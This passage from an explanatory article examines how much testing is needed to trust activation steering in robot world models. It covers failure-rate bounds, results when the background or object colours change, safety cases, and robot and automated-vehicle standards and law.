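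This simplification reduces the work needed to support a claim of reliability, but it also limits the claim. A model that is right about the volume in the glass may be wrong about whether the robot's elbow hits the bottle beside it. Thorpe and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the right simplification automatically is still an open problem, so for now a person has to anticipate which details matter.

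### How many trials it takes

Suppose an edit works in all of n independent trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5 per cent of the time is the 95 per cent upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives exact bounds for small tests of 13.9 per cent after 20 failure-free trials and 5.8 per cent after 50. To show that an edit fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a developer needs about 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,000 with one.

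When there are failures, the upper bound is the failure rate p at which a record this good or better would have a 5 per cent chance. Moving the taxi in TaxiGPT failed in 14 of 200 scenes, or 7 per cent, so the true rate for scenes like those could be as high as about 11 per cent. *CORE-RL* (2026), which calculates such bounds for robot controllers, distinguishes the confidence level from the reliability threshold. The confidence level, here 95 per cent, describes the strength of the evidence. The reliability threshold is the highest failure rate that someone is willing to accept, which has to be decided on grounds other than statistics.

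Comparisons need many trials too. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing a 60 per cent success rate from a 70 per cent one takes about 356 trials of each system, at the usual standards of evidence. Hong and colleagues ran 20 or 30 trials per task in their robot tests.

Small failure rates also add up over a long task. If each step works 95 per cent of the time and failures are independent, 20 steps in a row succeed with probability

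0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

For the whole task to succeed 99 per cent of the time, each step can fail only about once in 2,000 attempts. Showing this for a single step would take about 6,000 trials with no failures.

Real failures are often not independent. Suppose that 5 per cent of rooms confuse the robot at every step and the rest never do. Then 95 per cent of tasks succeed instead of 36, but the robot fails every task in the confusing rooms. Dependence also makes tests misleading. A developer who runs 30,000 trials in one room has learned almost nothing about other rooms, and the 3/n rule would greatly understate how often the robot might fail there. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials can be correlated because they share a set-up, an operator or one long session.

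### When the background changes colour

All these bounds assume that the trials resemble the conditions of use. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when they don't. They tested their own LeWorldModel and two other world models, PLDM and DINO-WM, on the block-pushing task Push-T. All three had learned from expert demonstrations. In each test, the model had to plan actions leading from one moment of a recorded run to a moment 25 steps later.

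| Test conditions | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded runs by an expert | 94% | 78% | 92% |
| Recorded runs of random movements | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Random movements, arm a different colour | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Random movements, block a different colour | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Random movements, background a different colour | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Random movements, arm a different shape | 26% | 52% | 18% |

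The colour tests used starting points and goals from random movements, so they should be compared with the second row. Changing the background cut LeWorldModel's success rate from about half to 6 per cent, although colour has no effect on how the block moves. LeWorldModel succeeded more often with green backgrounds, perhaps because the target is green in the ordinary version. Changing the colour of the arm or block hardly affected DINO-WM, but it had already lost most of its success when the recordings changed. PLDM did as well as before with a differently shaped arm. There is no obvious way to predict these weaknesses.

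A rare change can dominate the overall failure rate. If a system fails once in 10,000 runs under tested conditions and 90 per cent of the time with an unfamiliar background, and 1 run in 1,000 has such a background, the overall rate is

0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9 ≈ 0.001

This is ten times the tested rate. Thirty thousand clean trials with the usual background would give no hint of it.

Nobody edited activations in these experiments. But an edit can't be more reliable than the model's own predictions. Editing also changes the system under test, so a developer who has shown that a model works 99.9 per cent of the time has to test it again after adding a steering vector.

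### Safety cases, standards and law

Because testing alone is expensive, engineers in high-risk industries combine it with reasoning about the design. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. The argument starts with a claim, such as "the arm stays below 25 centimetres per second when a person is within a metre", and divides it into smaller claims until each has its own evidence.

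If the speed limit were a variable set inside a world model, the argument would need at least these parts:

1. The model knows when a person is within a metre.
2. Setting the limit keeps the predicted speed below 25 centimetres per second.
3. The real arm moves as predicted.
4. If any of this fails, something else stops the arm in time.

The third claim is easy to overlook, but in Tang and colleagues' models the robot's movements barely depended on the details of the prediction.

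Safety standards already call for arguments of this kind. UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, requires a safety case but leaves developers to justify what level of risk is acceptable. ISO 21448, for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a perception system misreading an unusual scene. A failed edit would be a hazard of this kind. The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles give one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative target. By the 3/n rule, showing this by driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or more than three years of non-stop driving by a thousand vehicles.

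The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, ISO's main standard for industrial robots, treats a speed limit that protects people as a safety function with its own reliability requirement. A common level for such functions allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. One robot would have to run for about 340 years without a dangerous failure to show that. Manufacturers instead use simple, duplicated circuits and calculate the combined failure rate from the known rates of the parts. Nobody can do this calculation for a steering vector, because the directions in a network have no known failure rates.

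The EU's AI Act doesn't set a failure rate either. It requires high-risk systems to have risk management, records, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. The provider must state the accuracy in the instructions. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The EU's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, also requires an independent assessment of safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning.

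### The evidence steering would need

An engineer who wanted to rely on the arm's internal speed limit would have to supply something like the following.

| Evidence | For the arm's speed limit |
|---|---|
| A stated operating range | The rooms, lighting, loads, speeds and lengths of rollout that the claim covers |
| Calibrated effects | Measured speeds at several settings, with the size of the errors |
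| Side-effect tests | The same runs with and without the edit, checking that the person's estimated position doesn't move |
| Detection of failed edits | The share of failures a monitor catches, how quickly, and how many false alarms it raises |
| A fallback | Proof that the arm can stop, or hand over to another controller, in the time left |
| Comparison with simpler controls | The same trials with a limit in the motor software, with retraining, and with no edit |
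| Outside replication | Another group's results on its own robot, with all settings fixed beforehand |

Detection may be the hardest of these. The probe used to make an edit can't also check it. Prediction error isn't a safe guide either, because successful and failed plans had largely overlapping errors in Maes and colleagues' tests. Accuracy alone isn't enough to judge a monitor, since one that detects the arm's speed only after the arm has hit someone would still score well. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) treats the problem as flagging a failing run as early as possible, so it reports detection time as well as accuracy.

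A monitor's miss rate has to be measured separately from the edit's failure rate. A developer needs about 30 failures, all caught by the monitor, to show with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than one in ten. If the edit rarely fails, the developer has to cause failures on purpose, and these may not resemble the ones that happen in use.

Wang and colleagues list several fallbacks for a system whose confidence is low: predicting fewer steps ahead, choosing more cautiously, asking for more data, switching to another controller or stopping. They also note that a planner favors states where its model predicts success, including states where the model is wrong. Confidence measured on ordinary data may therefore be too high for the states the robot reaches under that planner, so developers should check it again whenever the controller changes.

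Comparing steering with simpler controls could make the other evidence unnecessary. If ordinary motor software can cap the arm's speed, there is little reason to do it by steering a network. Steering is easier to justify for variables that no outside control can reach, such as the model's estimate of how slippery the floor is.

Even simple measurements need replication. *stable-worldmodel-v1* (2026), an earlier paper on the same platform, reported a 12 per cent success rate for DINO-WM on random movements, while the later paper reported 20 per cent. Chance could explain the gap if each test had about 50 runs, but results that vary this much could not support a claim of one failure in 10,000.

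### Uses that need less

People who work on steering can fairly reply that hardly any software has evidence of this quality, and that most uses don't need it. An engineer who gets a wrong diagnosis loses an afternoon. In Lei and colleagues' trials on real robots, steering raised success on two repair tasks from 18 to 38 per cent. That rate is far too low to support a guarantee, but the improvement could save a lot of work if the robot can try again and a person is watching.

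Imperfect steering can contribute to a safety case as long as the argument doesn't depend on it. An engineer could raise the predicted speed of a forklift inside a warehouse robot's world model, find the speed at which the robot's plans become dangerous, and then run the same situation with a real forklift on a test track. The track test will show whether the edit was inaccurate, and if it was accurate enough, the engineer has found a hazard that ordinary testing might have missed.

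This reply is right only as long as people use the edit for the purpose it was tested for. A slider that makes a ball roll roughly twice as fast is fine in a video editor. But someone could later use the same slider to generate a million clips for training a robot, without anyone watching them all.
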